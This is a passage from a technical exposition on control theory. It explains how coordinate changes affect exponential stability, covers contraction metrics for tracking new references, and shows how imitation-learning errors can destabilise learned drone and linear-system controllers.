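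The bound on tracking error is convenient for planning because it is linear in d̄. Sun and colleagues propose that a planner use it to choose references that stay clear of obstacles, with the required clearance calculated directly from d̄. The clearance is usable only if K/α is small enough. To keep a drone within 25 centimetres of its mark in a wind disturbance of 0.5 m/s², K/α has to be at most 0.5 seconds. The training constants give 20 seconds, which is forty times that limit.

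## What a change of coordinates does to the distinction

The error bounds of the previous section measure distance in the coordinates the engineer happened to choose, usually metres and radians. Other coordinates can give the same closed loop a different decay rate, or give it a rate where it had none. In 1999, Grüne, Sontag and Wirth, in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, proved that this is possible for almost any globally asymptotically stable system. The asymptotic stability must be uniform in the starting time. It must also be uniform over any disturbances that leave the equilibrium in place, such as motors that deliver between 90 and 100 per cent of the commanded acceleration. Unless the state has four or five dimensions, there is then a change of variables y = T(x) after which

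‖y(t)‖ ≤ e^(−t) · ‖y(0)‖

The constants are K = 1 and α = 1 for every such system, however slowly it converges in the original coordinates.

The map T must be invertible, send zero to zero, be differentiable everywhere, and be smooth in both directions away from the equilibrium. Its inverse need not be differentiable at the equilibrium, and the theorem depends on this. If T and its inverse were both differentiable there, the linearisation would keep its eigenvalues, so ẋ = −x³ would still have an eigenvalue of zero. On a bounded region, a change of variables that is smooth in both directions, such as converting metres to feet, multiplies distances from the equilibrium by factors between two positive constants, so it can change K but not α. Changing α therefore requires a less regular map, even for a linear system. For ẋ = −x/2, Grüne and colleagues set y = x² for positive x and y = −x² for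 negative x, which gives ẏ = −y.

### Measuring distance by the time left to travel

The proof starts from the Lyapunov function that the previous section used for asymptotic stability, for which V ≤ w₂(‖x‖) and V̇ ≤ −w₃(‖x‖). The upper bound on V means that the distance is at least w₂⁻¹(V), so V decreases at no less than w₃(w₂⁻¹(V)). Now choose a function h that is positive for V > 0 and never larger than either w₃(w₂⁻¹(V)) or V. Then V̇ ≤ −h(V), which involves V alone. Grüne and colleagues rescale V to W = ρ(V), where

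ρ(a) = exp(−∫ₐ¹ ds/h(s))

The integral is the time that a quantity decreasing at exactly the speed h(s) needs to get from 1 to a. Since V decreases at least that fast, this time grows by at least one unit per unit of real time, and W shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). The calculus confirms it: ρ′(a) = ρ(a)/h(a), so

Ẇ = ρ(V)/h(V) · V̇ ≤ −W

Because h(V) must never exceed V, the integral diverges at both ends, so W is zero at the target and grows without limit far from it.

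This step works in every dimension. W falls at rate 1 however slowly the system converges, and the slow convergence shows up instead in how W relates to distance.

### The cubic system on a new scale

For ẋ = −x³ with V = x², V̇ is −2V². Taking h(V) = 2V² gives W = √e · exp(−1/(2x²)). Dropping the constant factor leaves, for positive x,

y = exp(−1/(2x²))

The derivative of y with respect to x is y/x³, so ẏ = (y/x³)(−x³) = −y. The cubic system ẋ = −x³ therefore converges exponentially in y, with a rate of exactly 1, although it has no exponential rate in x.

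| x | y | Time to get there from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 · 10⁻⁶ | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 · 10⁻²² | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | about 3 · 10⁻²¹⁷² | about 5,000 |

The system still takes 49.5 time units to bring x down to 0.1, but an error of 0.1 is 2 · 10⁻²² on the new scale. Solving the bound on y for x gives x(t) ≤ x(0)/√(1 + 2t·x(0)²), which is the exact solution of the original equation, so the change of variables neither adds nor loses information. It could cause trouble in software, though, because y rounds to zero in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic once x is below about 0.026. A program that monitored y would treat a drone 2.5 centimetres from its target as exactly on it.

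The variable y fails as a global coordinate because it never reaches 1, however large x becomes. This happens because h(V) = 2V² exceeds V when V is large, which the rule h(V) ≤ V forbids. No other choice of h fixes this while keeping ẏ = −y exactly, because the cubic system reaches x = 1 from any distance in less than half a time unit, while a system obeying ẏ = −y takes arbitrarily long if it starts far enough away. Grüne and colleagues instead multiply y by a function that increases with x. If that function is x², the new variable z = x²y obeys ż = −(1 + 2x²)z, so it decays at least as fast as the exponential.

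A rate obtained this way gives poor error bounds in the original coordinate x. Under a disturbance d with |d| ≤ d̄, the variable y = exp(−1/(2x²)) obeys ẏ = −y + (y/x³)d. The factor y/x³ is never more than 1.16, so by the comparison lemma, y is eventually within 1.16·d̄. For d̄ = 0.001, this gives |x| ≤ 0.27, while the true error under a constant disturbance of that size is 0.1. Reducing d̄ to 0.000001 lowers the bound only to 0.19, while the true error falls to 0.01.

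### The exception in five dimensions

In one dimension, W is already a usable measure of distance. In higher dimensions, the level sets of W, the surfaces on which it is constant, may have complicated shapes, and T has to turn each of them into a round sphere. Grüne and colleagues slide every point along the gradient of W to one fixed level set, then map that set smoothly onto the unit sphere. The second step needs a theorem from topology. In n dimensions, the level set is a homotopy sphere, meaning that it has the same homotopy type as the (n − 1)-dimensional sphere, but the map requires it to be smoothly equivalent to that sphere as well.

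In 1999 mathematicians knew that the level sets of a Lyapunov function in n dimensions were smoothly equivalent to spheres for n = 1, 2, 3 and n ≥ 6, so the change of coordinates from asymptotic to exponential stability was proved only for those dimensions. The case n = 4 depended on the original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. *Global Linearization Without Hyperbolicity* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) uses Perelman's result to remove that exception. For n = 5, Michael Freedman's 1982 theorem gives a map onto the sphere that is continuous in both directions but not necessarily smooth.

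For systems without disturbances, Kvalheim and Sontag prove that any asymptotically stable equilibrium, in every dimension, has continuous coordinates around it in which the system is exactly ẏ = −y, which is stronger than an exponential bound. These coordinates extend to the whole region of attraction if every solution can be traced back indefinitely in time. The cubic system does not meet this condition. If the dynamics are smooth and n is not 5, the coordinates can also be smooth away from the equilibrium. They show that the same claim about smoothness for n = 5 is equivalent to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that every smooth four-dimensional homotopy sphere is smoothly equivalent to the ordinary one.

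An internal OpenAI model disproved that conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted a formal proof that a counterexample exists. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that the papers contain two separate proofs. The formal one uses a count of geometric objects called monopoles.

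Kvalheim and Sontag show that smooth linearisation fails for some five-dimensional systems if there is an exotic four-dimensional sphere, meaning one that is not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. Given such a sphere, a 1965 theorem by Morris Hirsch provides a smooth function on the five-dimensional sphere with one minimum, one maximum and copies of the exotic sphere as the level sets in between. Gradient descent on this function converges to the minimum from everywhere except the maximum. If smooth linearising coordinates existed, every path in them would be a straight line to the origin and would cross a small level set once. Sliding along those lines would then map the exotic sphere smoothly onto the ordinary one, which is impossible.

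The continuous statement still holds in five dimensions, and the 1999 theorem is unaffected because it never covered that case. The same argument rules out extending the theorem to five dimensions with K = 1 and equally smooth coordinates, because each path would then cross every sphere around the origin exactly once. It doesn't rule out a version with a larger K. This matters little to the engineer, since the five-dimensional counterexample still converges to its target.

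### Invariance against units

If a coordinate change can create a rate, exponential stability may not be a natural property. In *Input-to-State Stability, integral Input-to-State Stability, and L2-Gain Properties*, Kellett and Dower (2014) quote Sontag's principle that "notions of stability should be invariant under (nonlinear) changes of variables" and give a practical reason for it. Many design methods require the equations in a standard form, so engineers look for coordinates that produce this form and design the controller in them. If the stability property is lost in returning to the original coordinates, the controller may fail on the physical system.

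Input-to-state stability survives a change of coordinates. For any such change T, there are increasing functions a₁ and a₂, both zero at zero, with a₁(‖x‖) ≤ ‖T(x)‖ ≤ a₂(‖x‖). Substituting these bounds into the definition gives another bound of the same form, with a different fading term and a different gain. Kellett and Dower show that linear gain bounds do not survive. Under a constant disturbance d, the cubic system settles at x = d^(1/3). In the variable y = x³, it settles at y = d, so its steady error equals the linear system's.

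Accumulated squared error, the usual performance measure in control, also depends on the coordinates. For the cubic system started at x = 1 without a disturbance, the integral of x² over all time is infinite, while the integral of y² is 1/4. For any input-to-state stable system outside dimensions four and five, Grüne and colleagues transform the state and the disturbance so that the accumulated squared error never exceeds the squared initial error plus the accumulated squared disturbance. Every such system therefore has the same gain in suitable coordinates.

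The distinction is worth keeping because tolerances come in fixed units, such as metres between a drone's path and a wall or degrees of camera tilt. In suitable coordinates, ẋ = −x and ẋ = −x³ both decay at least as fast as e^(−t), but in the original coordinate x the second takes about a thousand times as long to reduce an error from 1 to 0.01. An engineer who needs the error to shrink within a set time has to know which of the two systems they have. Grüne and colleagues expect no practical consequences from their theorem, since finding the coordinate change T is no easier than proving stability with a Lyapunov function. They value it as evidence that Lyapunov's concepts are natural.

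Sontag's principle is the better guide to whether a system returns to its target and tolerates disturbances, because the answer shouldn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the state. It doesn't determine how close the system will be to its target after five seconds. That distance has to be specified in physical units, and a convergence rate helps only if it holds in those units.

### What a certificate must bound

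Many training methods look for a certificate V that satisfies V̇ ≤ −cV. The rescaling above produces such a function for every uniformly asymptotically stable closed loop, including the cubic one. So if V is merely positive away from the target and grows with distance, the inequality proves asymptotic stability and no rate for the physical error. The rate requires the two-sided bound from the first section,

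k₁‖x‖^a ≤ V(x) ≤ k₂‖x‖^a

with ‖x‖ measured in the units of the tolerance.

For the cubic system, W = exp(−1/(2x²)) satisfies the decrease condition but not the lower bound. It shrinks faster than every power of x as x approaches 0, so no choice of k₁ and a works. No other function can meet all the conditions, because the error would then decay exponentially, and in this system it does not.

This problem can arise in practice when a network learns its own coordinates φ(x) and uses V = ‖φ(x)‖² as the certificate. The proved rate then applies to φ(x), which can flatten near the target as exp(−1/(2x²)) does. One remedy is to add ε‖x‖² to V, with x in physical units, which gives the lower bound k₁ = ε. If φ is smooth, a finite k₂ exists on any bounded region, and showing that V̇ ≤ −cV for the new V proves a rate of c/2 with K = √(k₂/ε). A small ε makes K large. For example, ε = 0.01 and k₂ =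 4 give K = 20.

Another remedy is to make φ smooth in both directions, which guarantees quadratic bounds on any bounded region. Jongeneel (2026), in *On global Lyapunov functions being Morse*, shows what this costs. If every eigenvalue of the linearisation has a negative real part, some certificate of this form exists for the whole state space. Without that condition there may be none. Jongeneel's example includes the system

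ẋ₁ = −x₁³/4 + x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁³ − x₂³

The system is globally asymptotically stable, which follows from the Lyapunov function V = x₁⁴/4 + x₂²/2, whose derivative is V̇ = −x₁⁶/4 − x₂⁴. But this V grows only as the fourth power of x₁, and Jongeneel proves that no Lyapunov function for this system can grow quadratically in every direction. Near the target the dynamics are approximately ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = 0, and under them any such quadratic function increases from some states. So if training fails to find a certificate with quadratic bounds, the closed loop may still be asymptotically stable, but without an exponential rate.

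## Following references that were not in the training data

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one target. Subtracting a moving reference from the state gives an error with a fixed target of zero, but each reference produces a different error system, and a proof for one doesn't apply to another. A delivery drone that flies a new route each day would need a new proof each day.

A guarantee for one equilibrium may not even extend to another equilibrium. Manchester and Slotine (2015), in *Control Contraction Metrics*, give this example:

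ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂² + u, ẋ₂ = −6x₂ + 2x₁x₂

The policy u = −x₁² − x₂² makes the origin globally exponentially stable with K = 1 and α = 2. The point (3, √3) is also an equilibrium under zero input, so staying there is a feasible reference. But no controller can drive the system there from a state with x₂ = 0, because ẋ₂ is then zero whatever the input.

Low error on the training references is also weak evidence of low error on new ones. Suppose the hovering drone has to fly circles of radius 2 metres. Its policy still commands an acceleration of −2e − 2v, with e and v now measured relative to the moving reference, but it omits the reference's acceleration. The drone stays within 4 centimetres of the reference at 0.4 m/s, but the error is 89 centimetres at 2 m/s. A researcher who trained and tested only on slow circles would miss the larger error.

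Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control* that neural networks generalise well to unseen cases from "almost the same distribution" as their training set. A circle flown five times faster than in training may not come from such a distribution.

### Convergence between any two paths

Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, studied the stability of paths relative to one another instead of relative to a fixed target. Let x(t) and z(t) be any two paths of the same closed loop. Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller (2013), in *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability*, call the loop incrementally asymptotically stable if one class KL function β satisfies

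‖x(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − z(0)‖, t)

for every pair. Incremental exponential stability requires one K and one α such that

‖x(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ K · e^(−αt) · ‖x(0) − z(0)‖

again for every pair. The paths need not settle anywhere. In ẋ = t − x, an example from Rüffer and colleagues, every path eventually grows without limit, but the distance between any two shrinks as e^(−t). If a reference is itself a path of an incrementally stable closed loop, every other path converges to it.

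Convergence to one equilibrium doesn't imply either property. Consider a system in the plane, written in polar coordinates, where r is the distance from the target and θ the direction:

ṙ = −r, θ̇ = r

The distance to the target shrinks as e^(−t), so the target is globally exponentially stable with K = 1 and α = 1. Each path also circles the target as it approaches, and it turns faster when it is farther out. A path that starts at radius R has turned through an angle of R(1 − e^(−t)) by time t.

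Two paths that start in the same direction from the target, at radii R and R + ε, differ in direction by ε(1 − e^(−t)) at time t, when both are still roughly R·e^(−t) from the target. The sideways gap between them is therefore about εR·e^(−t)(1 − e^(−t)), which peaks at εR/4 when t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the paths start 10 centimetres apart, then 0.7 seconds later they are a metre apart if they started 40 metres out, and 10 metres apart if they started 400 metres out.

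Since R can be arbitrarily large, no single K works for all pairs. No β works either, because pairs with the same initial gap can later be arbitrarily far apart.

Rüffer and colleagues construct a more extreme variant of this system, in which the turning speed grows with the square of the distance. Every path converges to a point that moves steadily around a circle, so the closed loop follows one moving reference from any starting point. Yet two paths that begin 5 centimetres apart, 100 metres from the moving point, are 121 metres apart half a time unit later.

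The problem is less severe on a bounded region. Rüffer and colleagues prove that if all paths in a closed, bounded region converge uniformly to one bounded path, the loop is incrementally asymptotically stable there. In the polar example, paths that start within a distance R of the target even satisfy the exponential bound, with α = 1 and K = (R + √(R² + 4))/2, which is about 10.1 for R = 10.

### The condition on small displacements

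Nobody can check every pair of paths, but it is enough to check neighbouring ones. Write the closed loop as ẋ = F(x, t), and let δx be a very small displacement from one path to another at the same moment. The two velocities differ by F(x + δx, t) − F(x, t), which to first order is A·δx, where the matrix A contains the slopes of F at x. Hence

δẋ = A(x, t) · δx

This equation is linear in δx even when the closed loop is strongly nonlinear, but its coefficients change along the path, so the eigenvalue test for a fixed A does not apply.

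The remedy is to require that some length shrinks at every instant. Let V = δxᵀM(x)δx be the squared length of the displacement, where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues that may vary with the state. V changes because δx changes and because M changes as the state moves:

V̇ = δxᵀ(AᵀM + MA + Ṁ)δx

Now suppose that at every state and time

AᵀM + MA + Ṁ ≤ −2αM

where "≤" means that the left side minus the right side has no positive eigenvalue. Then V̇ ≤ −2αV, so the length √V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). Lohmiller and Slotine published this condition in 1998. A closed loop that satisfies it is contracting, M is its contraction metric, and α is its contraction rate.

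The convergence of neighbouring states extends to distant states, which can be joined by a curve made up of small displacements. Each displacement shrinks at rate α under the closed loop, so the length of the curve does too. The distance between two states in the metric is the length of the shortest curve between them, so it shrinks at least as fast.

Converting this distance back into ordinary units gives the same K as for a quadratic Lyapunov function. If the eigenvalues of M lie between k₁ and k₂, then

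K = √(k₂/k₁)

Manchester and Slotine print this ratio upside down in their main theorem, but their proof gives it correctly. Tsukamoto and colleagues also prove that, conversely, every incrementally exponentially stable system has a metric that satisfies the condition. *Incremental versus Differential Approaches to Exponential Stability and Passivity* states a similar converse only for systems with bounded A.

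With the identity matrix as M, distance in the polar example is ordinary distance, and the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2 at radius r is −1 + r/2. The condition therefore holds with α = 0.5 inside radius 1 and fails beyond radius 2.

A metric that varies with the state does better. The sum θ + r stays constant along every path because θ̇ = −ṙ, so the length √(δr² + r²(δθ + δr)²) shrinks at exactly rate 1 at every radius. At large r, this metric gives radial displacements a large weight because the rotation will soon turn them into sideways gaps. The ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue grows with r, so K still has no global bound. For a disc of radius 10, the formula gives K ≈ 102, ten times the value that suffices.

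### Adding the reference's own input

Following a new reference takes an input of its own. Let xᵣ(t) be the reference state and uᵣ(t) the input that makes the system follow it exactly. A simple law for a policy π is

u = π(x) − π(xᵣ) + uᵣ

When the system is on the reference, the control law applies the reference input uᵣ, so the reference is a trajectory of the closed-loop system. This corrects the drone's lag on fast circles. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) proves that, under conditions on the metric, the law follows every feasible reference that stays far enough inside a verified region.

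Without those conditions it can fail. Suppose a drone accepts velocity commands, so ẋ = u, and its policy commands the velocities of the polar example. The reference is a circle of radius 4 around the origin, flown at 6 radians per second. In coordinates that rotate with the reference, small errors obey a linear system with eigenvalues 1 and −3. One component of the error grows as e^t, so the drone leaves the reference, even though the reference is feasible and the same policy returns the drone to the origin from anywhere with K = 1 and α = 1.

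For a circle of radius ρ traversed at 1.5ρ radians per second, the larger eigenvalue is −1 + ρ/2, which is positive when ρ exceeds 2. The ordinary distance also stops contracting at ρ = 2.

The proof of contraction at every radius with the state-dependent metric covered only the original closed loop. The law adds a velocity uᵣ − π(xᵣ), which changes Ṁ by moving the state in directions that the original loop never took. Manchester and Slotine give the additional condition that motion along any input direction must leave all lengths in the metric unchanged. If the inputs act directly on some of the states and on nothing else, M must not depend on those states. In the polar example the inputs act on both states, so M has to be constant.

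### Control contraction metrics

The contraction condition tests a given policy. Manchester and Slotine also found a condition that tells a designer, before there is any policy, whether a policy could follow every feasible reference. For a system ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, a small displacement together with a small change in the input obeys

δẋ = A·δx + B·δu

The input change adds 2δxᵀMB·δu to V̇. If δxᵀMB is not zero, some δu makes V fall as fast as the designer likes. If it is zero, the input cannot affect V at that instant, and the displacement has to shrink without help:

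δxᵀ(AᵀM + MA + Ṁ + 2αM)δx < 0 whenever δxᵀMB = 0

A bounded metric that satisfies this at all states, times and inputs is a control contraction metric. If one exists, then for every feasible reference, some controller makes the system converge to that reference from any starting state, with rate α and K = √(k₂/k₁). *Control Contraction Metrics and Universal Stabilizability* (Manchester and Slotine, 2013) introduced this property as universal stabilizability. Manchester and Slotine's general controller finds the shortest curve from the reference to the current state and adds up small input corrections along it, so it must solve an optimisation problem while the system runs.

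One of their examples needs no such optimisation:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − x₁³ + x₂², ẋ₂ = u

The input acts only on x₂, so it can't affect displacements along x₁. In that direction the slope of ẋ₁ is −1 − 3x₁², which is never above −1, so ordinary distance is a control contraction metric for any rate below 1. The policy π(x) = −x₂ − (2/3)x₂³, used in the law above, achieves α = 0.5 with K = 1. This holds because (A + Aᵀ)/2 has diagonal entries −1 − 3x₁² and −1 − 2x₂² and off-diagonal entries x₂. Adding 0.5 to each diagonal entry leaves a matrix with no positive eigenvalue, because (0.5 + 3x₁²)(0.5 + 2x₂²) is always larger than x₂².

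This short calculation covers every feasible reference in the plane and uses none of them as training data. For larger systems, researchers such as Sun and colleagues train a neural network to produce the metric.

Because the certificate doesn't depend on a particular reference, it can also protect a system whose policy is still learning. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) describes a filter that corrects the input only as much as needed to preserve contraction while a reinforcement learning policy trains on the real machine.

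### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers all feasible references inside the region where the condition holds, with the same K and α for each. Under a disturbance of size d̄, the error ball has radius K·d̄/α for every such reference. Tests on a sample of references cannot establish this, however low the errors are. The guarantee still has three important gaps.

In the last example, holding x₁ at −1 is infeasible because ẋ₁ = 2 + x₂² there, which is positive for every x₂ whatever the input. The theorem then doesn't guarantee convergence, but a designer can still treat the mismatch between the reference and the dynamics as a disturbance. For the reference (−1, 0) with uᵣ = 0, the mismatch is 2, so the error ball has radius 1 × 2/0.5 = 4. The system settles at the origin, a distance of 1 from the reference.

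**Actuator limits.** Manchester and Slotine's theorem assumes that the controller can apply any input. To return the same system to rest at the origin from x₂ = 5, the policy commands u ≈ −88. If the actuator can deliver at most 1 in either direction, x₂ is still at least 4 after one time unit, but the guarantee with α = 0.5 requires an error of at most 3.03.

When the condition holds only in part of the state space, the argument applies only to paths that stay there. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Dissipation Potential* (2026) therefore states the result for regions that no path leaves once inside. Harapanahalli and colleagues instead require that the region contain a tube around the reference, with a fixed radius measured in the metric, and that the system start inside that tube. The system then stays in the tube because its distance to the reference can only shrink.

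Under the polar policy, Euclidean distance contracts with α = 0.1 inside radius 1.8. A tube of radius just under 0.5 around a reference that circles at radius 1.3 stays inside this region, so the guarantee covers a drone that starts within the tube.

In simulations by Harapanahalli and colleagues, some quadrotors started outside such a tube and left the verified region. The controller brought them back, but the theorem does not guarantee that it always will. The researchers leave keeping paths inside the region and respecting input limits to future work.

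### What incremental asymptotic stability gives

A system can follow every feasible reference without having a common rate. Take the cubic system with an added input, ẋ = −x³ + u. A policy that leaves the system's own feedback alone needs only u = uᵣ. Whatever the reference, an initial error e₀ shrinks to at most

e₀/√(1 + e₀²t/2)

so the system is incrementally asymptotically stable. The speed depends on the reference. When the reference stays at 3, the feedback is steep and an error of 0.1 halves in about 0.026 time units. When it stays at 0, the same halving takes 150 time units, nearly 6,000 times as long. A researcher who tested only references near 3 would measure a decay rate of about 27 and might expect it on the next reference too. No positive rate holds for all references, so the system is not incrementally exponentially stable.

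The bound is explicit here because the system is simple. For a neural network policy, an engineer usually knows at most that some β exists. If one does, the error on a new reference will eventually vanish, but the engineer can't tell how large it may become first.

Cho and colleagues prove an even weaker guarantee in general. They show that, if a contracting policy exists, the policy that maximises their reward brings the distance to the reference to zero in the limit. They obtain an exponential bound only when the discount factor, which sets the weight of future rewards, is below a threshold. Convergence in the limit does not bound the error along the way. In the polar example, all paths converge to each other in the limit, but the pair that began 10 centimetres apart first separated to 10 metres. A planner routing a drone past a wall needs a bound on that separation before the flight starts.

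## Errors in the learned model or policy

A contraction proof applies only to the exact dynamics and policy it assumes, and learning usually changes one or the other. A network may imitate a stabilising policy imperfectly, or an engineer may derive a policy from a learned model that differs from the real drone. Both errors act as disturbances, so the error-ball calculation covers them if someone can bound the error at every state the system visits. That bound is often missing for policies trained on an expert's demonstrations, and the error can then grow exponentially even when the dynamics and the expert's closed loop are both exponentially stable.

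### Where the errors enter

Suppose a policy π* makes the system ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u contract, and a network π̂ imitates it. Under the network,

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)π*(x) + B(x)(π̂(x) − π*(x))

The first two terms describe the contracting closed loop, and the third is the disturbance. The disturbance acts through the input matrix B, so it pushes the state only in directions the actuators can reach. The hovering drone's network may command the wrong acceleration, but it can change the drone's position only by first changing its velocity.

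Errors in a learned model have no such restriction. If an engineer proves that a policy π stabilises the model f̂, the real closed loop is

ẋ = f̂(x, π(x)) + [f(x, π(x)) − f̂(x, π(x))]

The term in brackets can affect any component of the state. It also depends on the action, so the model has to be accurate for the actions that π commands, even if the training data doesn't include them.

Suppose the drone's model omits air drag, which slows the real drone by 0.3 m/s² for each metre per second of speed. Around hover, this error is at most 0.3 times the distance from the target, and it lowers the guaranteed convergence rate from 1 to 0.21. The real drone converges faster than the model, at a rate of 1.15, because drag damps its motion. When the drone follows a reference at 5 m/s, the omission also adds a constant error of 1.5 m/s².

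### Lower rate, larger ball

Tsukamoto and colleagues assume that the imitation error has a constant part and a part proportional to the tracking error:

‖π̂ − π*‖ ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ · ‖x − xᵣ‖

Let b be the largest factor by which B can magnify an action. The earlier formulas for a disturbance with both parts then apply, with b·ε₁ in place of ρ and b·ε₀ + d̄ in place of d̄. The guaranteed rate falls from α to

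α′ = α − K·b·ε₁

and, if α′ is positive, the error ball has radius K(b·ε₀ + d̄)/α′. The constant part only enlarges the ball. The proportional part also lowers the rate, which stays positive as long as ε₁ is smaller than α/(K·b).

For the hovering drone, K ≈ 2.62, α = 1 and b = 1, so ε₁ must be below 0.38. The table assumes the network's commands are wrong by up to 0.05 m/s² at the target.

| ε₁ | Guaranteed rate | Radius in still air | Radius with a wind of 0.5 m/s² |
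|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 1.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 6.7 |
| 0.4 | none | none | none |

The limit is conservative. If the imitation error is a fixed linear function of the drone's state, it cannot destabilise the drone until ε₁ reaches 2. A loop that is only asymptotically stable may have no margin, as in the cubic system.

How to divide the error into two parts is partly a choice. An imitation error of 0.01·sin(100e) has a slope of 1 near the target, well over the limit, but it never exceeds 0.01. Treating it all as constant error gives a ball of radius 2.6 centimetres and leaves the rate unchanged.

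A designer can also remove the constant part of the imitation error. Sun and colleagues do so by adding the network's correction to the reference input and building the network so that the correction is zero when the tracking error is zero. Tsukamoto and colleagues do so by having a network learn the contraction metric and computing the action from it with a formula, so errors in the metric contribute only to ε₁.

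### Low training error on the wrong states

The bound on π̂ − π* has to hold at every state in the region where the system moves, but training gives only a low average error on the training data.

The gap is widest in imitation learning, where a network learns from recordings of an expert. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, the network learns to predict the expert's action from the state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that the training states come from the expert, but small errors when the robot runs lead it into states the expert rarely visited. Its actions are less reliable there, which can take it further from the expert's states.

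A good expert can make this worse by rarely straying from the target. Suppose every demonstration shows the drone hovering exactly over its mark in still air. The data contain a single state and a single action, zero. The stabilising policy −2e − 2v fits them perfectly, but so does 2e + 2v, which drives the drone away after the slightest nudge. This second policy has zero training error but an ε₁ of about 5.7.

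### A stable expert and an unstable imitator

More varied demonstrations do not necessarily solve the problem. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove this for systems that look easy to control. They use a strong form of stability, exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Let two runs of a system start from states x₁ and x₁′ and receive inputs u and u′. For some K and some factor a < 1 per step, the distance between them must satisfy

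‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ K·aᵗ·‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + K·Σₖ aᵗ⁻ᵏ·‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

where the sum runs over all steps so far. A difference in the starting state or in any single input therefore fades exponentially.

In their main theorem, this property holds both for the dynamics without a controller and for the closed loop with the expert. The dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic. The learning algorithm receives n demonstrations of H steps each, does not know the dynamics, and cannot experiment or ask the expert further questions. It returns a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, except that it may add random noise with the same distribution in every state.

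They construct a family of such problems for which some algorithm achieves an expected training error of at most C₁ε. Here ε = n^(−s/k) for chosen whole numbers s ≥ 2 and k, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n or H. Yet for every algorithm that returns a policy of the permitted kind, there is a problem in the family on which the expected extra cost in use is at least

C₂ · min{1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²)}

where L bounds the slope of the policy and M its curvature. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε = 1/n, keeping 1.05^H·ε constant while lengthening the task by 100 steps takes about 130 times as many demonstrations. The result applies to behaviour cloning, to methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations, and to reinforcement learning from recorded data, even if the algorithm knows the cost function.

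The core of the proof is a pair of linear systems with two states and two inputs. With a convenient choice of its free parameter, the coupled system is

x₁⁺ = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂⁺ = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

where ⁺ marks the next step, and the alternating system is

x₁⁺ = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ + u₂

Both systems converge exponentially to zero without any control. The expert for the coupled system uses u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0.6x₁. The expert for the alternating system uses u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. Each expert sets its own system's x₁ to zero in one step and shrinks x₂ to a fifth of its value.

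If all demonstrations start with x₁ = 0, they look the same for both systems. They show that the expert applies u₁ = −0.6x₂, but not how it responds to x₁. An imitator must choose a gain g and apply u₁ = −0.6x₂ + g·x₁. Each step multiplies an error in x₁ by 1.4 + g in the coupled system and by −0.9 + g in the alternating one. The coupled system is stable only for g between −2.4 and −0.4, and the alternating one only for g between −0.1 and 1.9, so no g works for both. With the best compromise, g = −0.25, the error grows by 15% per step in either system, and an error of 0.01 reaches 1 after 33 steps.

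Without control, the coupled system is stable only because x₁ and x₂ act on each other. The expert's term −0.6x₂ cancels part of this interaction, and its term −1.4x₁ compensates for the loss. The imitator copies the first term but not the second, which does not appear in its training data, so the system becomes unstable. Applying no control would avoid the instability but would not imitate the expert.

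The condition on ε₁ shows why the expert's stability doesn't help. The expert's closed loop shrinks the state to at most a fifth of its size at each step, so it tolerates a proportional error of up to 0.8. The imitator's gain on x₁ is wrong by |g + 1.4| in the coupled system and by |g − 0.9| in the alternating one. These errors sum to at least 2.3, so at least one is 1.15 or more, exceeding the 0.8 limit.

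A few noiseless demonstrations can determine a linear policy exactly, so linear policies alone would not complete the proof. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the runs in a separate region, where the expert's action depends on an unknown nonlinear function. The expert moves from there to zero in one step. The imitator's estimate of the function is slightly wrong, so it lands at a small nonzero x₁, and the instability magnifies the error. Smoothness matters because a smooth policy is almost linear near zero, so the demonstrations also determine its response to x₂ there.

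The result depends on the imitator's own closed loop being unstable. If that loop is exponentially incrementally stable, the extra cost is at most K(2 + L)/(1 − a) times the training error summed over the run, with no factor exponential in H. An algorithm that knew the dynamics could consider only policies that stabilise them, which is the aim of training with a certificate. If the dynamics are unstable without control and the state has enough dimensions, the lower bound worsens to C₂·min{2^H·ε, 1} and applies to every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it returns.

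In simulations of a system built like the one in the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the learned policies' control cost when deployed rose during training while their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable without control. They designed this system to be hard, so the experiment doesn't indicate how common such failures are in practice.

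### Remedies and their conditions

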